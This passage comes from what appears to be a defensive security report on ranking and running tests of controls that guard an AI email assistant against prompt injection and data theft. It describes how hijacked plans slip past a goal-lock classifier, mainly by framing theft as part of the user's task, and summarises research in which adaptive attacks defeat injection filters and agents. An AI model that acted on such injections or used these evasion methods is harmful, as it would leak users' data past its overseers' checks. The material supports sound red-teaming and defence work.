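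Here is how it might work for the tool restriction, again with invented figures. The company expects 20 attempts a year, and each theft would cost it $100,000. The team thinks the restriction has a bypass rate of 2% if it works, but sees a 5% chance that it doesn't work at all. A replacement costs $10,000 and would have a bypass rate of 2%. The team takes its estimates for the other four controls as correct. The expected costs for one year are:

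- $810 if the restriction works and the team keeps it
- $40,500 if it doesn't work and the team keeps it
- $10,810 if the team replaces it

Without a test, the team should keep the restriction, at an average cost of 0.95 × $810 + 0.05 × $40,500, or about $2,800. A test that was always right would let the team replace the restriction only if it was broken, which would lower the average cost to 0.95 × $810 + 0.05 × $10,810, or about $1,300. That test is worth the difference, about $1,500. A real test can miss a flaw, so the team should pay no more than this for one. Even a 5% chance that the restriction is broken raises the path's probability from 0.04% to 0.14%.

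Now suppose the test shows that the tool restriction works, and the team considers testing the goal-lock. The team is much less sure of this control and puts the chance that it does nothing at 30%. But even if the goal-lock did nothing, the expected loss would be only $5,400, less than the $10,000 a replacement would cost. The team would keep the goal-lock whatever the test result, so the test has no value for this decision.

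That conclusion depends on having tested the tool restriction first. Before that test, there was a 5% chance that the restriction was broken, so a useless goal-lock would have meant an expected loss of about $18,600 and would have been worth replacing. Testing in a sensible order can make some later tests unnecessary.

Few teams will have reliable figures for the number of attacks or the cost of a theft. Rough estimates are often enough, because more precise figures matter only if they would change what the team does.

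### The missing tool restriction

Schneider selects nodes 2, 3 and 5 and omits the tool restriction at node 4, which is the worst node to omit under the invented probabilities. The path would have a probability of 1.8% (0.9 × 0.02) if the controls at all three of his chosen nodes did nothing, and 2.0% if only the tool restriction did nothing.

He gives no reason for the omission, and node 4 seems to meet his criterion about delegated authority, since the assistant uses its access to files there on the user's behalf. He may have left it out because the restriction might be ordinary code, which a team can check with a few requests instead of hundreds. That would justify a shorter test, but not skipping it.

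An attacker may also be able to bypass the restriction. If it is only a sentence in the assistant's instructions, the injection that changed the assistant's plan could override it too. Separate code could enforce it instead, but that code would need a way to identify the current task. If it uses the assistant's plan for this, an attacker who changes the plan from "summarise this thread" to "collect the attachments" also changes which tools the code permits. A useful test would start with a hijacked plan, keep the user's original request for a summary, and check whether the code still blocks access to the file store.

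The omission also affects what Schneider concludes from his imagined results. He supposes that 15% of attacks get past the goal-lock and that the approval screen shows too little context. He then calls the path viable because the two controls he says remain, the allow-list and the approval screen, probably can't compensate. But the tool restriction also lies between the goal-lock and the outgoing email, and the attack would fail if that restriction held. His conclusion depends on the untested assumption that it doesn't.

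Node 1, which he also leaves out, is a better candidate for skipping. With the invented numbers, perfect content scanning would only lower the risk of a path that the company already accepts, and useless scanning would barely raise it.

### Tests that could change the OpenClaw score

The same criterion works with grades. The theft scenario in MATRA has a risk of 3 once the developer has added a sandbox, an email allow-list and output sanitisation. Van hamme and colleagues give that score, and applying their rule to single test results gives the other rows of this table:

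| Test result | Manipulating the agent | Getting the data out | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three controls work | High | Low | 3 |
| The email allow-list fails | High | High | 9 |
| Output sanitisation misses image addresses | High | High | 9 |
| The sandbox allows network access | High | High | 9 |
| A better injection filter halves successful manipulation | Moderate, at best | Low | 3 |

If any one of the three controls fails, the score could return to 9, because each control blocks a different way out and the attacker needs only one. This is true even of the sandbox, which made no difference to the score by itself. Once the other controls have closed the email and image routes, the sandbox is the only barrier on the last easy route. The importance of a test therefore depends on which other controls are in place. A team that ranked its tests before adding the allow-list would have ranked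 the sandbox too low.

A better injection filter can't change the risk score while all the ways to get the data out are closed, because the Low likelihood of that step already determines the score. If one of the other controls failed, a filter that lowered the likelihood of manipulation to Moderate would make the risk 6 instead of 9, provided that it covered every route by which instructions reach the agent.

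This is partly because the grades are coarse. In the earlier example with three open ways out, reducing the probability of successful manipulation from 0.5 to 0.4 would lower the probability of theft from 0.39 to 0.31. A company that suffers many attacks might well pay for that reduction. A team can use the grades to identify which single failures would be serious, but not to conclude that a moderate improvement has no value.

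The allow-list should be checked first because it may have a flaw that is visible without any test. The agent can answer support emails only if the list contains customers' addresses, and such a list probably contains the attacker's, since the attacker in this scenario is a customer. Van hamme and colleagues don't explain how the list would handle this. A useful control assertion must cover the content as well as the recipient: the agent never sends one customer's records to another customer, even in reply to a legitimate support request. A plain list of addresses can't enforce that, and if nothing else does, the risk is 9 before anyone runs a test.

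### ATLAS technique maturity as a tie-breaker

Two controls can come out about equal in all these calculations. Schneider suggests giving priority to nodes whose attack technique already has a record of real use, which a team can look up in MITRE ATLAS. This is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of technique maturity:

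- **Feasible:** someone has shown in research that the technique works.
- **Demonstrated:** the technique has worked in a red team exercise (a staged attack by friendly testers) or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used the technique in a real incident.

If two tests were otherwise equally useful, a team would thus test a control against a Realized technique before one against a Feasible technique, because attackers are more likely to try something that has already worked for others. In the cost calculation above, maturity would affect the number of attempts a year, not the chance that an attempt succeeds.

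Maturity should serve only as a tiebreaker because the level describes the technique in general, not whether a particular company's control would stop it or how much damage it would do if the control failed. Schneider warns against reading the level as a severity rating. It also depends on what researchers and victims have made public, so a Feasible technique may work well against a new agent that nobody has attacked yet.

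The maturity levels can change as MITRE adds evidence, so a team that uses them to order its tests should note which ATLAS release it used and check the levels again before the next round. MITRE introduced the levels in autumn 2025 with version 5.0.0 of the ATLAS data, which had 66 techniques and 33 case studies. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report that users can now filter the catalogue by maturity and that MITRE has moved to monthly releases. The May 2026 release has about 101 techniques and 57 case studies, according to CyberDefenders' glossary page *MITRE ATLAS*.

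### Earlier work on choosing security tests

Software testers connected risk models to security tests long before AI agents of this kind existed. *Model-Based Security Testing* (2012) describes how testers can use a risk assessment to decide what to test, starting with the highest risks, and then use the results as evidence for or against the assessment's assumptions. They also measure coverage by the share of risks tested, while ordinary functional testing often uses the share of requirements or parts of the system. Schneider's cycle follows the same idea, with an attack tree as the risk model.

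*An Advanced Approach for Choosing Security Patterns and Checking their Implementation* (2020) surveys several methods for turning trees into tests. One converts data flow diagrams into attack trees and extracts sequences of steps from them. In another, testers extract scenarios from threat trees and turn them into test scripts by hand. *STAF* (2025) uses language models to write test cases, including runnable Python code, from attack trees for cars. These methods make tests easier to produce, but a team still has to decide which results it needs.

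The older rule of testing the highest risk first is a sensible default, and it works if testers rank scenarios by the harm that would follow if the controls failed. If they rank scenarios by the risk that remains when the controls are assumed to work, they can end up starting where there are no controls to test. For example, the default OpenClaw installation has the highest possible score for theft, 9, because nothing blocks the ways out. The developer should add controls there before testing. Tests become most useful after the score has fallen to 3, because that score is only correct if the new controls work.

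### A procedure for ranking tests

A team can combine these ideas as follows:

1. Write down the decision that the tests should inform and the level of risk that would change it. For example, the company will release the assistant if fewer than 1% of attacks along the path would succeed.
2. Estimate each control's bypass rate, along with the best and worst rates that a test could plausibly find. For ordinary code, the worst rate may be 100%, because one configuration mistake can disable it entirely.
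3. Recalculate the root with the best and worst rates for one control at a time. If the decision stays the same, give that control a low priority.
4. Repeat the calculation for groups of controls that the same malicious text might defeat. Several failures together can change a decision that no single failure would.
5. Remove any control that the team would replace whatever the test found, or could replace for less than the cost of the test, and replace it.
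6. For each remaining control, multiply the chance of a result that changes the decision by the loss this would avoid, and subtract the cost of the test. Rank the controls by the result, using rough grades if there are no figures.
7. Break ties in favour of controls that protect several paths, and then by ATLAS maturity.
8. After each test, enter the result in the tree and rank the remaining controls again.

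With the invented probabilities and a limit of 1%, the tool restriction is the first node to test. If its bypass rate is close to 2%, no other single test can change the decision, and the team can move to another path. If the restriction does nothing and the team can't replace it before the release, the path has a probability of 2.0%. The goal-lock then becomes worth testing, because a bypass rate of 5% instead of 15% would lower that probability to about 0.7%.

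## What people decide and what can be automated

A spreadsheet could do most of the work of ranking tests, once it contains the tree, the estimates and the cost of each harm. Those inputs depend on judgement, and so does the use of the results. The method calls for six judgements:

| Judgement | Mainly a matter of | Example for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count | Value | Is a leaked salary list worse than a week without the assistant? |
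| Which attackers are credible | Local knowledge | Does a former supplier in a legal dispute want the company's contracts? |
| How likely a step is to succeed | Prediction | How often will the goal-lock miss a hijacked plan? |
| Which nodes to test | All three, through the other judgements | Should the tool restriction come before the goal-lock? |
| How much residual risk is acceptable | Value | Is a 1% success rate for attacks low enough for release? |
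| Whether an automated judge scored a test correctly | Fact, with some local knowledge | Does the address that received the file belong to a partner or a stranger? |

Tests can show that a prediction was wrong, so a team can compare software's predictions with people's and use whichever are better. How much a company should care about its employees' salaries is a value judgment that tests can't settle. If the company uses an answer suggested by software, it adopts that judgment, perhaps without noticing. Software can use local knowledge, such as the legal dispute, only after someone has written it down.

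Once people have made the other judgements, choosing which nodes to test is mostly arithmetic. But a person making the choice can also question those judgements, for example by asking what evidence there is that the tool restriction fails only 2% of the time.

### Schneider's argument for human selection

Schneider puts his position in one line: "Automate the probing; don't automate the reasoning about which nodes matter most." He defends it in only a few sentences, but the rest of his post supplies most of the argument:

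1. A bypass rate means little by itself. A rate of 15% may be harmless on one path and disastrous on another.
2. Its meaning depends on which paths pass through the node, which controls come later, and how much damage a successful attack would do.
3. The attack tree records this context.
4. Probing tools generate attacks, run them and score the results, but they don't supply this context.
5. The choice of nodes must therefore come from the tree.
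6. Deciding from the tree which nodes matter most takes human judgement.

The argument gives good reasons to base the selection on the tree, but not to have a person make it. A program can also find every node where paths meet and every path with a single control, and calculate how much each control matters. For the email assistant, that calculation ranked the tool restriction first, although Schneider left it out.

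A better reason to involve people is that the inputs need checking. A calculation takes the tree as given, while an engineer may know that a branch is missing or that a "restriction" is only a sentence in the assistant's instructions. Somebody also has to decide how bad each harm is. Neither reason shows that people are better at picking nodes once the inputs are right.

Schneider also warns that an attacker with a capable AI model can probe every control at machine speed. This weakens his own case, because if defenders could probe that easily too, a team could test nearly every control that software can reach. Selection would then matter mainly for tests that still take a lot of effort, such as checking whether people notice a hijacked email on an approval screen.

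### Software that builds the tree

The first reason to automate is the shortage of experts. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) cites industry surveys in which organisations either skip threat modelling or do it only for their most critical systems. The systems they leave out have no attack tree from which people could select nodes to test.

An earlier program, *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), automates part of the work for applications made of several AI agents. It extends MulVAL, a tool that derives attack graphs from facts and rules. The facts cover which agents exchange data, which language model each one uses, and which safeguards are missing. Under one rule, an agent counts as vulnerable to prompt injection if it takes user input, its model has a known weakness, and it has no input filter. The program chains such rules to list every path to the attacker's goal,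 then ranks the paths by risk.

People supplied the knowledge behind the ranking. The researchers wrote the rules and compiled a database of 44 attack records from three papers and their own experiments. They then attacked two applications, a trip planner and an automatic email responder, and found that ATAG's graphs contained all of those attacks. But they had written rules for those same attack scenarios, so the test shows that ATAG can represent the attacks without showing whether it would find one they hadn't thought of.

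Two of ATAG's simplifications could also mislead a team that used it to choose tests. It estimates the impact of a compromised agent by counting the agent's interactions with other agents. An agent with access to the payroll but only one such interaction would get a low impact score, even if the company considered a payroll leak serious. ATAG also treats a safeguard as either present or missing. If an analyst records an input filter as present, the prompt injection rule no longer applies and the path disappears, even if the filter misses 15% of attacks. ATAG would then give the team no reason to test the filter, although the path is closed only if the filter works.

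ThreatForest, developed at Amazon Web Services, automates more. Its language-model agents read an application's source code, write a list of threats, build a tree for each threat, match each step to a known attack technique, and propose countermeasures. Ordinary code then gives each step a probability and puts the paths an attacker is most likely to complete at the top of the report. This comes close to the automated selection that Schneider opposes.

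An expert can correct the description of the system, answer questions about it, and edit the list of threats. All three steps come before the software builds any trees, so the expert first sees the trees and probabilities when they are finished. Leo and colleagues say that experts must review the output before production use.

The ThreatForest evaluation covered seven sample cloud applications, one of them a generative AI chatbot. ThreatForest produced an average of 12 threats, 14 trees and 241 steps per application. Three language-model raters scored each item, and another model could confirm or lower their scores. On a scale where 0.5 is "acceptable" and 0.75 is "good", the threats, trees and countermeasures averaged between 0.63 and 0.68. Human experts could review the ratings, but the published scores reflect only how language models rated model-generated output.

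The raters found only 29% of the technique matches defensible. Poor matches affect the ranking because a step's probability depends partly on how similar its description is to the matched technique. Even a correct match is little evidence of whether a particular company's control would stop the step. The matching should be easy to improve, because a single request to the same language model, without the specialised matching component, raised the defensible share to 63%.

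Missing trees are harder to notice. For the chatbot, ThreatForest listed 12 threats but built only nine trees, so at least three threats had none. A team that chose its tests from those trees would never consider the controls against the threats that had no tree.

### Software that searches for attacks

Other systems carry out attacks and use the results to decide what to try next. Their designers argue that this replaces guesses with evidence and finds combinations that people would miss.

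*AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attacks ordinary computer networks, not AI agents. The researchers built it to write scenarios for a Singaporean cyber defence exercise, where experts had needed up to 30 person-months to develop two attack paths. With full access to the network, AEGIS looks up known vulnerabilities, tries each exploit separately, and then searches for a sequence that reaches a goal. It runs real exploits during the search and backtracks when one fails. People set the goal, helped the software evade detection, and chose three of the generated paths for the exercise. The researchers say AEGIS cut the work from months to days.

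Six teams of defenders each faced two scenarios written by people and one from AEGIS, without knowing which was which. The 75 participants with usable responses rated the two kinds almost the same for learning, engagement, believability and challenge, with average differences of at most 0.04 points on seven-point scales.

Those ratings show that the scenarios were equally good for training, but they don't show whether AEGIS finds the attacks that matter most. Its two scenarios compromised three and four machines, while the human-designed ones compromised 11 and 28. AEGIS largely depends on catalogued software vulnerabilities, and the attack on 28 machines used none. However, AEGIS found default passwords and open ports that the organisers hadn't intended to leave in the network, which a defender would also want to know about.

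Tung and colleagues also tried two existing language-model tools on the network, and neither got from one machine to another. They blame poor decisions, such as dismissing an exploit without trying it. They judged these decisions by their own experience of what skilled testers do, not by the performance of people given the same task. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, so the failures are weak evidence about newer models.

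DTap-Red attacks AI agents in more than 50 simulated services, including copies of Gmail and PayPal. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) give it a harmful goal and a program that checks whether the goal has been achieved. DTap-Red chooses where to place malicious instructions, observes the result and revises the attack, up to ten times for each goal in the benchmark. It also records what worked before. People therefore supply the root of the attack tree, and the software searches for a path to it.

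Seventeen specialists spent about 16,000 hours over 20 months on the project. Their work included turning company policies and regulations into the goals at the roots of the trees, writing the checks and reviewing the attacks.

The agents refused nearly all the goals when the researchers stated them openly. In 1,998 tasks where a third party hid the instructions, the attack success rate ranged from 17.7% against the OpenClaw agent with GPT-5.5 to 55.7% against an agent built with Google's ADK framework and Gemini 3 Pro. In the text, the researchers call Claude Code the most robust agent, at 25.2%, but their detailed results show a lower rate for OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 on these hidden attacks. The figures aren't estimates of how often attacks succeed in ordinary use, because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on another agent.

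Instructions hidden in tool descriptions, or in the packaged "skills" that some agents load, succeeded more often than instructions in outside data such as emails. A team that expected email to be the main danger, and so chose only nodes that test email controls, would have missed the more successful routes.

*T-MAP* (2026) describes a search for requests that make an agent cause harm through its tools, with the user as the attacker. The search keeps the best attack for each of the 64 combinations of eight kinds of harm and eight styles of attack, and uses successes in one combination to improve attacks in another. It also records which sequences of tool calls tend to work.

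On average across five environments, 57.8% of T-MAP's final attacks on GPT-5-mini achieved their full harmful purpose. A similar search that didn't analyse the agent's actions reached 32.5%, and single attempts without a search reached 1.9%. T-MAP also found an average of 21.8 different successful tool sequences per environment, compared with 12.8 for the simpler search. This is good evidence that software can use results to choose where to look next. But the researchers took the eight kinds of harm from earlier work, and the search has no cell for any other kind. They also tested T-MAP in sandboxes, without many of the permission checks a company might have.

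The same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote T-MAP's attacks and judged whether they succeeded. Its scores correlated with those of human annotators at 0.83 on 96 samples. That correlation is high, but a judge can rank attacks in nearly the right order and still count too many as successes. Chen and colleagues avoid model judges because an attacker that learns from a judge's scores may learn to fool the judge. They check the simulated services instead, for example to see whether a payment went through. A team could likewise check whether a stolen attachment reached an outside mailbox. Where no such check exists, Schneider recommends that people review a sample of the automated scores.

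Most of these systems rely on people more than the word "automated" suggests. People chose the goals for AEGIS and DTap-Red, the kinds of harm for T-MAP and the attack rules for ATAG. Only ThreatForest proposes the threats itself, and an expert can edit them. The division is similar in Dreadnode's commercial product. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) say that operators decide what to probe, while the agent chooses and runs the attacks, reducing weeks of work to hours. The disagreement with Schneider is therefore about the choice of nodes below a root that people have set or approved.

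### How reliable human judgement is

Evidence that people select well would strengthen the case for human selection, but MATRA's expert ratings are untested and don't provide it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on far more practice, describing how a Microsoft team used a common threat model to guide its attacks on more than 100 products. It also acknowledges open questions about how to run such exercises and doubts about how well they work. Experience on that scale is a good reason to take a team's choices seriously, but it can't show how many serious weaknesses those choices missed.

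Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements*, measured a more basic skill. Attack-defence trees are attack trees that also include the defender's countermeasures as nodes. The 25 participants were students, researchers and professors, and 80% had never studied the notation. After a training video, they did three kinds of task:

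| Task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Yes/no questions about a concrete tree, such as a burglary | 91% |
| True/false questions about abstract fragments | 78% |
| Adding or changing nodes | 61% |

Guessing would score about 50% on the two reading tasks but almost nothing on the editing task, so the raw scores exaggerate the gap between reading and editing. If participants guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about 81% of the answers about concrete trees and 57% of those about abstract fragments. Even with this adjustment, they were better at reading a concrete tree than at changing one. Scores for changing trees ranged from 0 to 100%.

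A reviewer of a machine-made tree has to correct mistakes as well as find them. The study's participants were academics and were not asked to decide which node to test, so the study doesn't show how well a security team would choose.

Larger trees are also harder to review. *Automated generation of attack trees with optimal shape and labelling* (2023) notes that trees with different shapes can represent the same attacks. Its method looks for the smallest one, so that an analyst has fewer labels to read. A tired reviewer facing 241 steps per application, as in ThreatForest's evaluation, may approve what the software proposes without checking it.

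### Checking the selection

Neither side has shown that its way of choosing nodes finds the failures that matter. A team can use both and check the results:

1. People write down the harms and the acceptable risk before they see any output from the software.
2. Software proposes branches, estimates and a ranking, and people correct them with what they know about the system.
3. People choose the nodes and record a reason for each choice and each important omission.
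4. The team also tests some of the unselected nodes, drawn at random.

The reasons for skipping something should be specific enough for someone to check. A colleague can check "Skipped the tool restriction because separate code enforces it" by reading the code, but "Skipped because low priority" is too vague to check.

This report infers the need for random tests from the gaps in the evidence above; they are not part of Schneider's method. They are meant to estimate what the selection misses. A failed control, such as the useless content scanning in the email example, counts as a miss only if knowing about the failure would have changed a decision.

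Suppose a tree has 40 controls. The team selects 10 and draws 6 of the other 30 at random. If one of the six is a miss, the best estimate is that 5 of the 30 are, though a sample this small leaves a lot of uncertainty. If none is a miss, there could still be several. With 10 misses among the 30, a random sample of six would avoid all of them with probability:

C(20, 6) / C(30, 6) ≈ 6.5%

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 11 misses, the probability of six clean results falls to 4.6%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, six clean results rule out 11 or more misses, but not 10. Fifteen clean results rule out four or more. A few random tests can expose a very poor selection but can't prove that a selection is good, so it makes sense to run more of them where automated probing takes few resources.

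The team can use the same tests to compare human and automated selection. An analyst and a program rank the nodes independently. The team tests the top choices from both, along with the random sample, and counts how many results in each group change a decision. If the analyst's choices do no better than the random ones, the analyst's judgement is adding little. If the program's choices do better than the analyst's, the team has a reason to rely on the program more in the next round.

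Random tests can only reach nodes that are already in the tree. To look for missing nodes, the team can give a search system such as DTap-Red the root goal without showing it the tree. If an attack succeeds and doesn't match an existing path, the team can add a branch for it.

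## Testing one node and measuring how often its control fails

A node test attacks a single control at that control's own input, which Schneider calls direct access. To test the goal-lock this way, a tester calls the classifier directly with the input it would receive if the earlier steps of the attack had succeeded. A tester who started from the inbox would waste more than half the attempts, because only 45% of malicious emails would get past content scanning and the trust filter under the invented probabilities from the selection example. The goal-lock might also look reliable only because few attacks reached it.

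The measured failure rate is the attacker's chance of getting past the control after reaching it, which is the probability to use for that step in an ordered AND. The test doesn't show whether an attack can reach the control.

### Testing the goal-lock

In Schneider's outline of the test, the tester states the control assertion, sets up the access, defines success and failure, and runs the attacks. The details below are one way to carry out these steps.

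"The goal-lock detects hijacking" is too vague to test. A testable assertion would be "When a user asks for a summary of an email thread, the goal-lock stops at least 95% of plans that would collect or forward files." The assertion includes a rate because the control is expected to make some mistakes.

The tester then fixes the preconditions, which are that the malicious text is in the assistant's context and has already changed its plan. The tester also records the classifier's version, instructions and alarm threshold, since changing any of them could change the result.

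For the attack sample, Schneider suggests prompts that vary in subtlety, encoding and indirection. However, the goal-lock compares a plan with a task, so the tester needs hijacked plans as well as malicious emails. The tester can get them by running the assistant in a sandbox with the other controls off, feeding it malicious emails, and saving the plans that serve the attacker. If the assistant ignored an email, its plan doesn't belong in the sample, because the goal-lock should let that plan through and the tester would wrongly count a bypass.

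The sample also needs ordinary plans, because a classifier that stopped everything would have a bypass rate of zero and be useless. A goal-lock that wrongly stops 2% of ordinary plans would interrupt 20 legitimate tasks a day for an assistant that handles 1,000. Someone would soon ask for a less sensitive threshold, which would let more attacks through. The tester should therefore report the bypass rate and the rate of wrongly stopped plans at the same threshold.

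Before the first run, the tester decides what counts as a bypass. The simple case is a hijacked plan that the classifier allows. A classifier timeout counts as a bypass if the assistant continues without an answer, and as a block if the assistant stops. A run also counts as a bypass if the alarm comes after the files have been sent.

The tester then runs the sample and counts. Here is an invented result for 300 hijacked plans:

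| How the plan departs from the user's task | Plans | Bypasses | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly | 75 | 1 | 1% |
| In another language or an encoding | 75 | 4 | 5% |
| Over several steps that each look harmless | 75 | 12 | 16% |
| By presenting the theft as part of the task | 75 | 28 | 37% |
| **All plans** | **300** | **45** | **15%** |

The overall bypass rate matches the 15% that Schneider assumes in his example, but it depends on the mix of plans. If 60% of the sample had been open departures, 20% encoded ones and 10% each of the other two kinds, the same classifier's rate would have been about 7%.

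Testing the classifier directly also leaves out the code that acts on its output. If that code ignores the classifier's alarms, the goal-lock provides no protection. A tester can check this with a few requests to the assembled assistant.

### Testing the approval screen

A person makes the decision at the approval screen, so the test starts with what that person can see. The tester assumes that a hijacked assistant has already drafted an email to an outsider, attached a contract and asked for approval. The tester then lists what a reviewer would need to see to refuse: the full address, the attached files, the user's original request, and the message that prompted the assistant to write. If the screen doesn't show these, as in Schneider's hypothetical example, the test can end there.

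Adding the assistant's reasoning to the screen might not help much, because a hijacked assistant could claim in it that the user wants a lawyer to see the contract. Ordinary code should supply the address, file list and original request on the screen. The tester should also include hijacked emails with convincing explanations, to see whether reviewers trust the explanation more than the facts beside it.

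If the screen does show enough, the tester can measure how often reviewers notice a hijacked request. Suppose each of 20 reviewers gets two hijacked requests among 40 ordinary ones, with the mail tool set so that no email leaves the company. The hijacked requests should be rare, because reviewers who expect half of all requests to be hijacked will look harder than usual. The tester counts the hijacked requests that reviewers approve and the ordinary ones they refuse.

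*Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, a summary of a 2025 guide by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, includes tests of what happens when the human checker is unavailable. These tests can be run without a reviewer. For the email assistant, the message should stay unsent if nobody answers.

### One counterexample or a rate

For a control made of ordinary code, such as the allow-list, one counterexample disproves the assertion, and sending the same message again would reveal almost nothing new. The tester should instead vary the input, for example by putting the outside address in the copy field or using a calendar invitation. If every attempt fails, the test has shown only that the control blocks those variations, so someone should also read the code and the list.

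To test a claim that the goal-lock stops at least 95% of hijacked plans, the tester has to estimate how often it fails, because one bypass doesn't disprove the claim. The estimate depends partly on chance.

### How many attempts to run

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If testers repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate for attacks drawn in the same way. The Wilson interval is a common choice because it works fairly well for small samples and low rates. For an observed rate p and n attempts, with z = 1.96, its two ends are:

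(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For an observed bypass rate of 15%, this gives:

| Attempts | Bypasses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 7.1% to 29.1% |
| 100 | 15 | 9.3% to 23.3% |
| 300 | 45 | 11.4% to 19.5% |

Schneider suggests 30 to 50 attempts for a rough estimate at a low-impact leaf, and a proper sample-size calculation for nodes where a failure would do more damage. He also warns against assuming that 300 attempts will always give a margin of error under five percentage points. The number needed depends on the failure rate p and the margin m, and is approximately z²p(1 − p)/m². At 95% confidence (z = 1.96), a five-point margin takes about 196 attempts if the failure rate is near 15% and 385 if it is near 50%. A two-point margin at 15% takes about 1,225.

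The precision a test needs depends on the decision it informs. In the selection example with a limit of 0.1%, the path became unacceptable when the goal-lock's bypass rate reached about 37%. The whole interval from 40 attempts is below that rate, so 40 attempts would be enough for this decision. Showing that the goal-lock stops at least 95% of hijacked plans takes a larger sample. With 300 attempts, the tester can claim a bypass rate below 5% with 95% confidence only if eight or fewer attempts bypass the goal-lock.

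A result of zero needs a confidence interval too. If none of n attempts succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the bypass rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. That limit is about 1% after 300 attempts with no bypass and about 7% after 40.

All these figures assume the attempts are independent, but testers often write a few attacks and use software to vary them, and variations of the same attack tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of variations per original attack and r is the correlation between their results. With ten originals, 30 variations of each and a correlation of 0.2, 300 attempts give about as much information as 44 independent ones. The approval test has the same problem if a few reviewers approve nearly everything. If reviewers approved 12 of the 40 hijacked emails, the Wilson interval would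 be 18% to 45%, but the real uncertainty would then be greater.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt independently has a probability p of success, the OR rule gives the chance of at least one success in k attempts:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has an independent 15% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts will succeed at least once about 80% of the time. The true figure could be higher or lower, depending on the kind of plan the attacker uses. In the invented table, an attacker who picked one of the four kinds at random and used it for all ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. An attacker who knew to present the theft as part of the task would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 99% of the time.

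### When the judge makes mistakes

A goal-lock that returns "allow" or "stop" is easy to score, but other results are harder. Testers may need to read a long transcript to find out whether an assistant followed hidden instructions, so they often have another language model judge each attempt.

When people review a sample of the judge's scores, as Schneider recommends, they can measure its mistakes with two figures. Sensitivity is the share of real bypasses that the judge counts as bypasses, and specificity is the share of blocked attempts that it counts as blocked. The tester can then correct the observed rate:

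true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judge flagged 45 of 300 attempts as bypasses, an observed rate of 15%. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected rate is 0.10 / 0.85, or about 11.8%. About 32 of the flagged attempts were real bypasses and 13 were blocked attempts that the judge misclassified. It also missed another three or four bypasses. The 95% interval for the corrected rate is 7.5% to 17.0%, or wider if the tester is unsure of the judge's error rates.

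The corrected rate is sensitive to specificity because most attempts fail, and the judge can mistake any failure for a success. With a specificity of 0.90 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate would be 6.3%. If a control lets through only 0.5% of attacks, a judge with a specificity of 0.95 would report about ten false bypasses for every real one. When real bypasses are this rare, testers should check a sample of the reported failures by hand, as well as every reported success, which is manageable when there are few of them.

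A single accuracy figure isn't enough for this correction. The summary of the Cloud Security Alliance guide lists an automated scorer with 91.5% accuracy. If only 5% of attacks succeeded, a scorer that labeled every attack "blocked" would be 95% accurate but miss every bypass.

### Attackers who adapt

The main objection to a measured bypass rate is that the tester's attacks are not a random sample of future attacks. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation within the sample but not for attacks that nobody included. Attackers can also study a control and adapt until they get past it. In the invented table, if every attacker presented the theft as part of the task, the goal-lock's bypass rate would be 37% instead of 15%, and the rate for the whole path would rise from seemingly well below the 0.1% limit to the limit itself.

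The difference can be much larger in practice. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers). The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which repeatedly revised the most successful attempts, and success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences. Two defences that use special prompts to keep the model on the user's task let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones.

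Their tests of filters are the closest to a test of the goal-lock. They attacked four classifiers that screen text for malicious instructions. To succeed, an attack had to get past the filter and hijack the model behind it. The attacking software, which received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, succeeded more than 90% of the time against three filters and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many successful instructions looked like routine company procedure, so a stricter filter would also have blocked a lot of legitimate text.

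These figures are for a very capable attacker, with plenty of computing power and feedback that a stranger sending emails wouldn't normally get. A goal-lock might be harder to fool than a text filter because the attacker can't write the assistant's plan directly, but that needs to be tested. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

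The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had reached a similar conclusion in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of agents that used a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists developed new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. They tested the new attacks on different user tasks from the ones used to develop them, so the 81% wasn't just the result of fitting an attack to the test. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments.

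A node test can follow the same two stages. Attackers first get a fixed amount of time to break the control, with whatever feedback a real attacker might obtain. The tester then freezes their best attacks and measures how often they succeed on new tasks. Without the second stage, the reported rate would be too high, because some attacks look best only by luck. The report should state how long the attackers had and what feedback they received, since "15% after two days of adaptive attacks" is much stronger evidence than "15% on a public list of prompts".

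Attacks that have worked on more robust models are also worth including. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was less common.

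### Rates measured on recent agents

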